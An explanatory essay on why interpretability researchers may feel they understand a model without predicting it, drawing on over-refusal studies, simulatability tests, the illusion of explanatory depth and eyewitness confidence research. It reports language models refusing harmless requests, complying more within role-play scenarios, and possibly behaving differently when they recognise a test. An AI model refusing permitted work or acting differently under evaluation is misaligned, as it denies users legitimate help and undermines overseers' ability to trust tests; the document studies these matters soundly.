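# When Researchers Feel They Understand a Model but Cannot Predict It

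## What is the difference between feeling that one understands a model and being able to predict it?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained AI model has learned and why it responds as it does. This is hard because nobody writes a modern model's rules by hand. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a very large collection of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts until the model predicts text well. Researchers can read every number and still, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, have little hope of using them to predict the response to a new prompt. So they build tools that turn the numbers into something a person can take in, such as a highlighted word or a diagram. People who read such an account may well feel that they understand the model, but whether they can predict what it will do next is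 a separate question, which can be tested.

Suppose a model refuses the harmless request "How to deliver a knockout punch in boxing?" A researcher runs a tool that scores each word by how much it contributed to the refusal, and "punch" scores by far the highest. She immediately feels that she understands what happened. She concludes that safety training taught the model to refuse requests about violence, and that a violent word triggered the refusal here. A colleague then gives her ten more harmless requests that each contain something alarming, such as strangling a tangle of Christmas lights or destroying an inbox before Monday. She predicts that the model will refuse all ten, but it answers every one.

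The case is plausible. The requests come from a test in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025), which contains 340 harmless requests worded to seem risky. Meta's Llama-3.3 refused 5.4% of them, counting partial refusals. At that rate, it would answer all of ten randomly drawn requests about 57% of the time (0.946 to the tenth power is about 0.57). The tool's output is also plausible. On a smaller Llama model, Yuan and colleagues found that a popular scoring method called SHAP picked out words already annotated as likely triggers with an accuracy of 0.82, so it tends to mark the word a person would have suspected anyway.

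The tool may have been right that "punch" mattered to that one refusal. But the researcher herself inferred a rule about violent words from it, and other rules fit the same refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) identifies the cue as the innocent wording left after removing the openly harmful words from harmful requests in the training data. In the model's internal activity, the harmless requests it refuses are closer to this leftover wording than the harmless requests it answers are. If that is right, she should have been watching the phrasing around "punch". *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) adds that the telltale words vary between families of models. Qwen and Gemma models often react to "sneak" and, oddly, to the word fragment "ians", while Llama models show a more diffuse pattern. A rule about words might therefore work tolerably on one model and badly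 on another, and she can't tell from a single highlighted refusal which kind of model she has.

### Two things to measure

The researcher had plenty of *felt understanding*, which is a person's own sense or rating of how well they understand a model. But she lacked *predictive skill*, which is how often a person correctly predicts what a model will do on inputs they have not seen it handle. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a review of 97 user studies, calls these subjective and objective understanding. It found that explanations tended to raise subjective understanding but had mixed effects on objective understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both in the same 200 people, by counting their correct predictions and then asking them in a survey to rate their own understanding.

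It also matters how a study asks people to express their confidence. A *global rating* is a single judgement of one's overall understanding, usually given after the task, such as "I'd put my grasp of this model's refusals at six out of seven." *Item-level confidence* is how sure a person is of one particular prediction, stated when they make it. For example, they might be 90% sure that the model will refuse the question about Christmas lights and 60% sure of their prediction about the inbox.

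Confidence in individual predictions is much easier to check than a global rating of understanding. One can collect every prediction the researcher made at 90% confidence and count how many came true. If half did, her 90% confidence corresponds to about 50% accuracy. A global rating of six out of seven can't be checked this way, because nobody has specified what share of predictions a six should get right. Global ratings can still help in comparing people, by testing whether those who rate themselves higher also predict better, but they don't show which of one person's ten predictions to distrust.

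Some studies measure something between feeling one understands a model and being able to predict it. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had people rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" People were rating the explanation for a single item, so someone could give it a 7 and still feel unsure about the next prediction.

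### What interpretability tools produce

The tool in the boxing case produced a *feature attribution*, an explanation that marks which parts of an input mattered most to the model's output. The simplest way to make one is to hide each word in turn and record how much the output changes. SHAP, a more elaborate method, uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit among the words. Either way, the researcher sees a sentence with some words shaded darker than others. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cautions that attributions show which inputs matter but not what the model does with them, and that different methods can explain the same prediction in substantially different ways.

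Other tools let researchers examine a model's internal activity. At any given point while the model processes a request, this activity is a long list of numbers. The list is very hard to read because a single position in it often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to break this activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for instance, the list has 2,048 numbers, and the autoencoder represents it with 50 features out of 32,768. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, or at the words it makes the model more likely to write.

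The same paper gives an example of how satisfying such a find can be. Of the several features that make up the model's refusal pattern, only one, number 2191, produces the opening word that carries the causal effect. That word is "as" or its Chinese equivalent, presumably because refusals begin with something like "As an AI". This is a neat and specific result about how a refusal starts, but the boxing researcher could not have used it to predict which requests trigger one.

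*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to her question. It revises an earlier account, in which a single direction in the model's activity explains refusal, and looks for features shared by several kinds of refused request as well as features specific to one kind. To find them, it compares harmful requests that the model rightly refused with harmless ones that it rightly answered. It leaves out wrongful refusals to get a cleaner signal. That seems sensible, but a refused question about boxing is a wrongful refusal, and the same features may not explain it.

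Identifying a *circuit* is more ambitious still. A circuit is a set of model parts, and the connections between them, that researchers credit with carrying out a particular computation. They draw it as a diagram in which the nodes are features or components and the arrows show information passing from one to the next. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, draws this diagram for a "replacement model", in which parts of the real model are swapped for more readable components trained to approximate them. The arrows therefore describe the replacement model, and researchers have to check separately how far they hold for the real one.

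### Testing prediction

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that researchers largely judged interpretability on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed several experiments to replace it, two of which have become standard.

In *forward simulation*, a person predicts a model's output for a given input. The prediction is correct if it matches the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. The boxing researcher's ten predictions were an informal test of this kind.

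In *counterfactual simulation*, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the model's output for an altered version of the input. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally had the person say what to change in the input to get a different output, but Hase and Bansal switched to predictions because they are easier to collect in bulk. In one of Hase and Bansal's items, the model classified the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and one explanation attributed this to the words "funny" and "moment". The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and changed a few other words, but left "funny" and "moment" in place. A reader who relied on the explanation would expect the classification to stay positive, and it did.

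Counterfactual simulation uses variations on a case that has already been explained to the person, whereas forward simulation can use any input. A person can therefore pass one and fail the other. The boxing researcher might correctly predict that the model will answer when "punch" is changed to "serve" and boxing to tennis, yet wrongly predict its responses to all ten of her colleague's requests.

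Both tests are unreliable if people predict the model's output on examples they have already seen explained, because the explanation can reveal the answer. LIME, an attribution method in Hase and Bansal's study, shows the model's predicted probability beside the word scores, so people tested on those same examples could read off the output. Hase and Bansal counted three earlier studies that used the same examples for explanation and prediction. Their own forward test used different examples for each. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations, then predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs. After reviewing the original 16 with explanations, they predicted the outputs on the new inputs again. The change in accuracy between the two rounds measured what the explanations had added.

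Explanations can still leak the answer when they are shown on examples separate from the test items. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a language model stood in for the human predictor and neutral labels such as "Class_0" replaced the category names. One sham explanation revealed only that Class_0 corresponded to "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet it beat every other concept-based explanation in the comparison. Baer and colleagues could safely show explanations on the test items themselves because their heatmaps marked the part of a curve that the decision was based on and left people to work out the decision.

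A high score can also come from somewhere other than the explanation. On the harmless requests in Yuan and colleagues' test, a person who had never looked at an attribution and always guessed "it will answer" would have been right about Llama-3.3 roughly 19 times in 20. What counts is the gain over predicting without help. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets this out for the counterfactual test as two rounds of prediction:

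ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

Here x is the original input, y is the model's output for x, x′ is the altered input, e is the explanation, and P is the predictor. The explanation's value, which can be negative, is the accuracy of ŷ₂ minus the accuracy of ŷ₁.

In many recent studies the predictor is a language model, and the results are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own behaviour help predict it, while *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that confident, specific and often wrong explanations misled the stronger predictors. Such studies provide evidence about explanations but not about felt understanding, because they have no human participants whose confidence could be compared with their accuracy.

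### Where testing stops

Researchers should test a model whether or not they feel they understand it, but as Doshi-Velez and Kim pointed out, a system that does a complex task is almost never completely testable, because nobody can list all the situations in which it might fail. Behaviour in one setting can also be a poor guide to behaviour in another. In Yuan and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1 refused only 3.9% of the harmless single requests. When they placed other requests inside long role-play and translation scenarios, it complied fully with 70% over the first five turns and 56% over all twenty. The scenario requests were harder, since many of them would be unsafe on their own, but a researcher who had concluded from ten answers that this model nearly always complies would have been wrong again. Barez and colleagues discuss a further problem, which is that a model may recognise a test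 and behave differently in it.

Someone deciding whether to release a model, for example, eventually runs out of test results and relies on the judgement of people who have studied how it works inside, and on how confident those people seem. Barez and colleagues suggest that false confidence may be the most insidious risk of studying models' internals. In their hypothetical example, a team examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no circuit for deception. The report is true, but readers can very easily take it to cover the whole model.

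Jurors who did not see a robbery similarly have to decide how much to trust a witness's confidence when she identifies someone. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, often by staging events and comparing each witness's confidence with her accuracy. They have found that how well confidence predicts accuracy depends a good deal on when and how the witness is asked. The same basic method can be applied to interpretability without much trouble, by recording a researcher's confidence at the time of a judgement and then checking the judgement against what happened.

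It is less clear whether the findings also carry over, because the comparison is only an analogy, so each finding has to be checked separately. A witness remembers one past event that cannot be repeated, whereas a researcher predicts any number of future ones, often with the tool's output in front of her, and can run the model again. Item-level confidence closely resembles a witness being 90% sure that this is the man. A global rating is more like a witness saying that she is good with faces, and evidence about one of those statements may tell us little about the other.

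## Where does the feeling of understanding come from, and is prediction a fair test of it?

Psychologists have studied global ratings of understanding for more than twenty years, mostly with household devices. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people believe they know how such devices work in far more detail than they do, and named this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. According to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, their participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from sample explanations of a crossbow at levels 1, 4 and 7. They then rated their understanding of items such as zips and can openers (48 items, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*) and wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of them work.

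After each account of a device, participants rated their understanding again. According to Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, they also rated it after a question that experts consider central to the device, and a last time after reading an expert's explanation. Ratings dropped sharply over these steps, and participants were often shocked at how little they knew.

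The illusion was largely confined to causal knowledge. It appeared for devices and for natural phenomena such as tides, but *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that Rozenblit and Keil found no illusion for procedures and a much weaker one for facts and narratives. Someone who overestimates how well she understands a can opener may therefore judge quite accurately whether she can cook pasta or retell a film. This is evidence that general overconfidence does not explain the whole effect.

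Keil's suggested causes apply fairly well to interpretability. A person looking at a bicycle can see how the parts connect, and may mistake what she sees for something she knows. If she can name the brakes and say what they do, she may assume that she also knows how the brake lines and pads work. People also seldom have to explain a mechanism and have little idea what a complete explanation would contain, so they rarely discover the gaps in their own. Similarly, a researcher can see which inputs an attribution highlights, or recognize a feature labelled "refusal", without knowing what the model does with them.

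Part of the illusion may come from a vague question, though. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked 83 undergraduates about a zip and a manual air pump. Some rated how well they understood each device in general, as in the original experiments, while others rated how well they understood its physical workings. The more specific question eliminated the illusion for the pump and shrank it for the zip. With the vague wording, people had probably been rating how well they knew what the device does. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" She wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves.

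Wilson raises another possibility, regression to the mean. People who happen to rate themselves unusually high the first time will tend to rate themselves lower the second time, whatever they do in between. But this alone would not lower the average across everyone, and it doesn't explain why ratings for procedures don't fall.

All these experiments compare one self-rating with another. A person whose rating drops from five to three now thinks she understands the device less well, but nobody has counted how often she could predict what it would do.

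### The same test with an explained model

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted the procedure to a machine-learning model and added a prediction test. Participants played private lenders on a fictional loan platform. A random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees, estimated each applicant's risk of default from seven facts, such as credit history and number of dependents. Participants saw 16 applicants at a time in a spreadsheet. Each cell was coloured by its SHAP score, red if that fact raised the estimated risk and blue if it lowered it. Participants could also load new applicants, or invent one and see the model's estimate.

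Forty people did this on a video call with a moderator, and 107 did it online by themselves. Chromik and colleagues defined the self-rating scale for them. A 1 meant knowing which facts the model uses, a 4 meant knowing their relative importance, and a 7 meant knowing the effect of each value and how the values interact. These definitions remove much of the vagueness that Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had found in the original question. The average ratings were as follows.

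| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the model's estimates without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing out how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online participants rated their understanding above the middle of the scale before they saw any explanations, and the explanations raised their ratings by only about 0.4. Writing out how the model works lowered ratings significantly in the moderated group but not in the online group. The moderated group spent about eleven minutes on the writing and the online group under seven, so the online participants may not have tried hard enough to notice the gaps in their understanding.

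In six of the test's eight questions, people made a forward prediction by choosing which fifth of the risk scale the model's estimate fell in. In the other two, they picked the riskiest or safest of three applicants. The moderated group got 2.85 questions right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. So people had learned something, but only enough to get about one more question right than by guessing. The online group's answers were further from the truth than the moderated group's, yet its members were more confident in them.

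Chromik and colleagues did not give anyone the prediction test before the explanations, so the explanations may account for all of that extra answer or none of it. The final drop in ratings came just after people read how many of their eight predictions matched the model's, and it was a sensible response to a poor score. It is more worrying that ratings did not fall after the test itself, because people got most of the questions wrong and did not realize it while answering.

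These were educated lay people, and researchers might do better, though Ylikoski doubts that they are immune. His reasons are that scientists have the same minds as everyone else, they have no expert answer to check their explanations against, and their journals give detailed rules for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations. He offers this as a hypothesis and has no measurements of scientists to support it.

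### What raises the feeling without adding skill

Familiarity is probably the most common cause of the feeling of understanding. According to AFT's *Why Students Think They Understand—When They Don't*, a column from an American teachers' union, people judge what they know partly by how familiar the material is and partly by whether they can recall some of it. A student who recognises every line of a chapter can therefore feel certain before an exam and still do badly. Likewise, a researcher who has looked at a circuit diagram for a month will find it easy to read, whether or not it is right.

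*The Flatland Fallacy* describes how simplistic explanations can also give people, including psychology researchers, the feeling that they understand something complex. Giving an explanation may itself make it more convincing. Ylikoski cites experiments in which people judged an event much more probable once they had an explanation of how it could come about. This evidence suggests that the researcher who attributed the refused boxing question to safety training against violence would have become more confident in her theory just by working it out.

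Detail can mislead because it takes work to collect. Ylikoski suspects that scientists often assume they have explained an event when they have learned more facts about what led to it, even if those facts don't bear on the question. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) gives a similar case, in which someone believes she understands how memories form because she understands the anatomy of the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form them. Ylikoski also points out that a scientist who has worked hard to master a difficult theory can confuse understanding the theory with understanding what it describes. Researchers who read circuit diagrams of a simplified replacement model run this risk, since they can become fluent in the diagrams without learning how closely the real model matches them.

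Other people's knowledge can have a similar effect. Wilson describes a study by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb in which people rated their own understanding of a made-up phenomenon higher when they read that scientists understood it.

Some evidence also suggests that people feel they understand a model better when it seems confident. In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) had 112 people in the United States guess whether individuals earned more than $100,000 a year, with the help of a model's predictions. After each of 16 cases, participants rated how well they understood the model's decision-making. Ratings were 4.6% higher when the model was confident and 3.2% higher when the participant was confident. When both were confident, ratings were 4.7% to 7.8% higher than for the other combinations.

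These differences are small and may partly reflect real understanding. Papantonis and Belle did not test people's understanding case by case, so participants may have understood the cases better when the model's confidence was high. One of the four groups never saw the model's confidence, so some of the effect may come from the cases themselves, such as how obvious the answer looked.

One group of participants saw only the model's predictions, while another also saw its confidence, its error rates and SHAP explanations. The two groups' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly. But in a nine-question test, the group with explanations was better at naming the most influential facts, working out which changes would reverse a prediction, and predicting the model's output. When asked which fact mattered most for one particular person, 64.3% of this group answered correctly,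 and nobody in the other three groups did. So the explanations added skill, but people who saw only predictions didn't feel that anything was missing. Papantonis and Belle think these people had projected their own reasoning onto the model. The two groups that saw the model's confidence but no explanations rated their understanding lower than the group with explanations did, perhaps because seeing the model's uncertainty made them more careful.

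### Is the feeling worth anything?

Philosophers of science disagree about how much weight the feeling of understanding deserves. J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that it is a poor guide to good explanation. As Ylikoski reconstructs the argument, people are generally overconfident, and overconfidence inflates their sense of understanding, which makes that sense highly unreliable. Trout would give up the notion of understanding altogether. Ylikoski replies that Trout cites no studies of how people judge explanations, and that critics have since attacked the general findings on overconfidence. Keil's experiments are better evidence for mistrusting the feeling because they do not depend on those findings. They also don't require abandoning the notion of understanding, since people can overestimate their understanding only if understanding exists.

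Henk de Regt defends understanding without relying much on the feeling of it. He and Dennis Dieks argued in 2005 that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. This is a skill, so other people can check whether someone has it. But it is a skill in using the theory, and as Ylikoski notes, people can understand false and outdated theories.

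Stephen Grimm takes a more favorable view of the feeling of understanding. Ylikoski cites him for the point that it is a fallible indicator of understanding, and a fallible indicator can be useful if one knows roughly when it fails. Keil suggests that people also use the feeling to decide when they know enough to stop looking, and they need some such signal to finish studying a subject.

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), C. Thi Nguyen argues that if people stop inquiring when things feel clear, anything that easily produces that feeling can make them stop too early, and others can exploit this deliberately. Conspiracy theories are one of his examples. This can also happen without anyone intending it. A researcher who tries several interpretability tools and keeps the one whose output makes the most sense to her has selected for clarity and perhaps little else.

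The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often the feeling of understanding misleads, and none of these arguments includes an error rate for scientists. Measuring that rate requires comparing the feeling with something independent of it.

### Is prediction a fair standard?

Ylikoski treats understanding as an ability that people can show by controlling something, predicting what it will do, or answering questions about why it behaves as it does and what would happen if circumstances changed. Other things being equal, the wider the range of situations someone can predict, the better they understand. But he adds that prediction is only one criterion, and that in some clear cases it gives a different result from the others.

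A sailor with a tide table can predict high water to within minutes without knowing that the moon affects the tides. Shiffrin and colleagues give a more surprising example, that of Isaac Newton. In the 1690s, Samuel Pepys asked him to compare three bets: at least one six from six dice, at least two from twelve, and at least three from eighteen. Newton correctly calculated that the first is the most likely (the chances are about 67%, 62% and 60%), but his verbal explanation of why would have produced wrong answers for slight variants of the problem. Shiffrin and colleagues add that engineers design aircraft wings with mathematical models that work quite well, while admitting that they cannot fully explain them. Some experts dispute this and point to the equations of fluid dynamics, but manufacturers still test their designs in wind tunnels.

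People also sometimes predict an AI model well while stating the wrong rule for what it does, and a statistical tool can predict a model's output from its internal activity without identifying what causes that output. A good prediction score therefore doesn't establish understanding. Changing the problem slightly, as with Newton's dice, is a much better test of whether the explanation contributed to the success.

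People can also understand something without being able to predict it in detail. A meteorologist can't say whether it will rain in London on a given day three months from now, and a biologist who knows how natural selection works can't say what today's beetles will have become in ten million years. Both still understand something about their subjects, and both can make coarser predictions, for example that July will be warmer than January, or that heavy use of an antibiotic will tend to favour resistant bacteria. If they couldn't do even this, we would begin to doubt their understanding.

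The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks AI models are too complex for the detailed understanding that many researchers want. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out the case against *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to trace a model's behaviour to specific parts and circuits. Models, like the weather, consist of huge numbers of components with many weak connections between them. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists don't add up the contributions of individual neurons. A model also may not reason in steps a person could grasp, just as drivers often can't explain why they chose one parking space over the one beside it.

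The most interesting part of the argument is that an explanation a person can keep in mind is more than a billion times smaller than the advanced model it describes. The model's learned numbers take up terabytes, whereas the explanation is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph captured what the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. The paragraph will leave out the unusual cases that follow no simple rule, and much of the danger lies in those cases.

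This argument seems right against a short explanation of everything a model does, but it is weaker against a short explanation of one behaviour. The law of gravity fits on one line and explains much about the tides, although no one could write down the state of the ocean. Similarly, a brief account of why a model refuses harmless requests could be useful for prediction without settling every individual request. It might lead us to predict, for instance, that rewording the innocent part of a request will change the refusal rate more than removing the alarming word.

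Hendrycks would not necessarily object. AI Frontiers recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of single neurons or circuits, on the grounds that higher-level analysis is often enough to understand or predict a complex system. The two sides disagree about where to look for understanding, but both can accept that someone who understands a model should be able to predict something about what it will do.

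Prediction is therefore a fair test when the explanation supports the kind of prediction being made. A researcher who claims to know why refusals become more common can misjudge one borderline request without having failed, but she has a problem if she predicts more refusals under some condition and finds fewer. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, thinks that scientists can live with incomplete explanations if they treat them all as provisional and try to prove them wrong, which requires committing to something that could fail.

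The researcher in the boxing example predicted ten refusals and got none, but her ten misses are closer to one mistake repeated than to ten separate mistakes. Suppose she had been 90% sure of each prediction. Each should then have had a one in ten chance of being wrong, and if the predictions were independent, the chance of missing all ten would be one in ten billion. However, they all came from the same rule about violent words, so they would fail together if that rule was wrong.

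Her predictions rested on the attribution and on three assumptions of her own: that one refusal was typical, that "punch" mattered because it was violent, and that other violent words would work the same way. Any of these assumptions could be the mistake, so the misses don't show that the attribution was wrong either. Ylikoski notes that even the person who proposes a hypothesis often finds it hard to separate its essential parts from the background assumptions. The misses do count against her confidence, because she was 90% sure of the predictions themselves, and that figure should have allowed for a mistake at any step.

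## How well does an eyewitness's confidence predict accuracy?

Psychologists stage crimes so that they know who the culprit is and can count how often confident witnesses are wrong. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) describes the usual experiment. People watch a video or live performance of a crime, such as a purse snatching or a robbery at a cash machine. Later they look at a lineup of photographs, often six. Some see a culprit-present lineup, which contains the culprit and five *fillers*, innocent people who look similar to him. Others see a culprit-absent lineup, in which another similar-looking person replaces the culprit and represents an innocent suspect. Each witness either picks someone or says that the culprit isn't there, and then states how confident she is.

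The experiment needs lineups with and without the culprit because police don't know whether their suspect is guilty. If every lineup contained the culprit, no witness could pick an innocent suspect, and researchers couldn't study that mistake, which can send innocent people to prison.

Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1970s. At first they concluded that confidence was almost useless as a guide to accuracy, but many now think it is an excellent guide under good conditions. Much of the change came from analyzing the same kind of data differently.

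### Three ways to measure the relationship

Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite surveys from the early 1980s in which 56% of jurors, 73% of police officers and 75% of prosecutors believed that more confident witnesses tend to be more accurate. Only 40% of defence lawyers agreed. The US Supreme Court had already named confidence as an important factor in judging an identification in 1972.

The early experiments seemed to support the defence lawyers. Researchers scored each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, then correlated these scores with the witnesses' confidence. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlations generally fell between .00 and .20.

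These calculations included witnesses who had rejected the lineup, whose confidence turns out to be much less informative. In 1995 Sporer and three colleagues combined 30 experiments and found a correlation of .41 among witnesses who had chosen someone. It makes sense to focus on this group because only a witness who has picked the defendant will testify against him. *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure*, a later study from the Netherlands, also found the relationship among witnesses who chose someone.

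An effect of .41 is medium to large by the usual conventions, but psychologists kept citing the 1995 paper as evidence that the relationship is weak. American courts took the same view. In 2005, Georgia's supreme court advised trial judges to stop telling jurors that they may consider a witness's certainty. Since 2012, New Jersey has instructed juries that confidence is generally unreliable.

The courts were relying on a statistic that doesn't answer their question. Juslin, Olsson and Winman pointed out in 1996 that the correlation can be low even when witnesses have perfect *calibration*, which is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgements that prove right at that confidence. Suppose 100 witnesses say they are 60% sure, and 60 of them are right. Another 100 say they are 80% sure, and 80 of them are right. Nobody could ask these witnesses for a more accurate account of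 their own reliability. When calibration is perfect, the correlation r works out as

r = (standard deviation of confidence) / (standard deviation of accuracy scores)

Here every witness's confidence is 0.10 away from the average of 0.70, so the standard deviation of confidence is 0.10. The accuracy scores are 140 ones and 60 zeros, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46. The correlation is therefore 0.10 / 0.46, or about .22. If half the witnesses had instead said 10% and half 90%, again with perfect calibration, the correlation would be 0.40 / 0.50, or .80. It would be higher because the witnesses' confidence varied more, not because they were better calibrated.

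The correlation therefore depends heavily on the choice of experiment. If everyone watches the same short video in good light, witnesses will differ little in how well they remember the thief, and the correlation will be low however well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Accuracy and Confidence in Person Identification* reports a strong relationship when witnessing conditions vary widely. The correlation can also be high when witnesses are poorly calibrated. If everyone who was wrong said 90% and everyone who was right said 100%, the correlation would be 1, even though every witness who was 90% confident was wrong.

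The same caution applies to studies that correlate people's ratings of how well they understand an AI model with their scores on a prediction test. If nearly everyone rates their understanding five or six out of seven, the correlation may be low only because the ratings hardly vary.

Juslin and colleagues proposed a calibration curve instead, which shows the share of witnesses who were right at each level of confidence. For witnesses who chose someone, each point on the curve is

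calibration at confidence c = 100% × (correct suspect choices at c) / (all choices at c, including fillers)

In 2006, Neil Brewer and Gary Wells plotted accuracy against confidence for witnesses who had watched a video of a thief and a waiter. Wixted and Wells report that 26.6% of the choices made with 0 to 20% confidence were right, compared with 84.9% of those made with 90 to 100% confidence. A juror would want to know how confident a witness had been. Yet the correlations between confidence and accuracy in the same experiment were only .32 for the thief and .36 for the waiter, which many psychologists would have read as evidence against relying on confidence.

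The most confident witnesses in that experiment were a little overconfident, since they should have been right at least 90% of the time. But jurors have a narrower question. If the witness had picked a filler, the police would have known at once that she was wrong, and there would be no trial. Jurors need to know how often a witness who has picked the suspect, with a given degree of confidence, has picked a guilty one. The third measure answers this by leaving fillers out:

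suspect accuracy at confidence c = 100% × G(c) / (G(c) + I(c))

G(c) and I(c) are the numbers of guilty and innocent suspects whom witnesses identified with confidence c. Many experiments don't name one person in the culprit-absent lineup as the suspect, so researchers estimate I(c) by dividing the number of wrong choices made from those lineups with confidence c by the number of people in each lineup.

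Leaving out fillers makes a large difference. Wixted and Wells imagine a study with eight-person lineups in which highly confident witnesses correctly pick the culprit 80 times and wrongly pick someone from a culprit-absent lineup 80 times. Their calibration score is 50%. But if the lineups are fair, only about one in eight of the wrong choices, or 10, will be of the suspect, so suspect accuracy is 80 out of 90, or 89%. The same witnesses look much more reliable by the second measure because it excludes the roughly 70 times they picked a filler.

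Wixted and Wells then applied this measure to the research that had persuaded the courts. They could obtain the original data for only three of the 30 experiments in the 1995 review, but these had an average correlation of .37, close to the .41 for the full set. In these three experiments, 61.4% of suspect identifications were correct at the lowest level of confidence and 97.0% at the highest. Random choices would have been correct 50% of the time in two of the experiments and about 67% in the third, so the least confident witnesses did only slightly better than chance. In 15 later experiments with a 100-point confidence scale, an average of 63.7% of suspect identifications were correct at the bottom of the scale and 97.1% at the top.

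The 97% figure doesn't count a witness's choice of a filler as an error, so it should be compared with AI researchers' accuracy only cautiously. A researcher who wrongly predicts that a model will refuse a request is simply wrong. Calibration is a closer comparison because it counts every wrong choice a witness makes. When Wixted and Wells counted fillers as errors in the 15 later experiments, average calibration was almost perfect. So people can know quite well how far to trust a particular judgement, at least about a face they have seen and in a carefully run test.

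### Real witnesses

People who watch a staged theft know that nobody will go to prison because of them, so the results might not hold for real crimes. *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups* (Wixted, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) tested this by analysing 348 six-person lineups from robbery investigations in Houston. The witnesses did not know the suspects, and the officers who ran the lineups did not know which photograph showed the suspect. Witnesses chose the suspect 114 times, a filler 104 times and nobody 130 times.

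Nearly half the choices were therefore definite mistakes, but few of the mistaken witnesses had been confident. Highly confident witnesses picked 71 suspects and 17 fillers. Witnesses with low confidence picked 15 suspects and 54 fillers, so only 22% of their choices were suspects, compared with the 17% expected from random choice.

Nobody knows for certain which suspects were guilty, but Wixted and Wells suggest a rough way to estimate how many were. In a fair six-person lineup, a witness who doesn't recognise anyone is five times as likely to pick a filler as the suspect. The 17 confident choices of fillers therefore imply about three confident choices of innocent suspects. If three of the 71 suspects were innocent, about 96% were guilty.

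Wixted and colleagues made a more careful estimate by assuming that a witness either recognises the culprit or guesses. If half the lineups contained the culprit, suspect accuracy was 97% at high confidence, 87% at medium and 64% at low. A second model with quite different assumptions about memory gave similar results. Both models assume that the lineups were fair. The researchers checked 30 lineups by giving 49 people only the culprit's description and asking them to pick out the suspect. These people picked the suspect 18% of the time, about what chance would produce.

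Some additional evidence of guilt did not depend on a model. Investigators reported independent evidence against 85% of the suspects witnesses identified, but only 52% of suspects in lineups where the witness picked nobody. That judgement was partly subjective, but a team of five researchers reviewed it and changed very little.

*Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) provides a better test of the models. It compares the Houston estimates with the known results of a large mock-crime experiment by Ayala, Smith and Wells, which had 6,230 participants and procedures much like Houston's. Suspect identifications made with high confidence were about 97% accurate in both. Wixted and Mickes then pooled the laboratory lineups, ignoring which ones contained the culprit, and used the model to estimate the proportion that did. The model estimated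 45% when the true figure was 50%, and 60% when it was 61%. For Houston, the same model estimates that only 35% of lineups contained the culprit.

Critics had suggested that innocent suspects in Houston might have resembled the culprit more than the fillers did, which would make the accuracy estimates too high. Wixted and Mickes refitted the model to allow for this and found no sign of it. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the test still depends on the model's general assumptions about how witnesses choose.

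Confidence is also somewhat informative in a *showup*, where the police show the witness one suspect, with no fillers, and ask whether he is the culprit. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* compares witnesses' confidence with the other evidence in the files of two American law enforcement agencies. The evidence was generally stronger when witnesses were more confident, but only up to moderate confidence. Wixted and Mickes estimate that high-confidence identifications in showups are roughly 80% accurate, well below the figure for good lineups.

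### When the witness had a poor view

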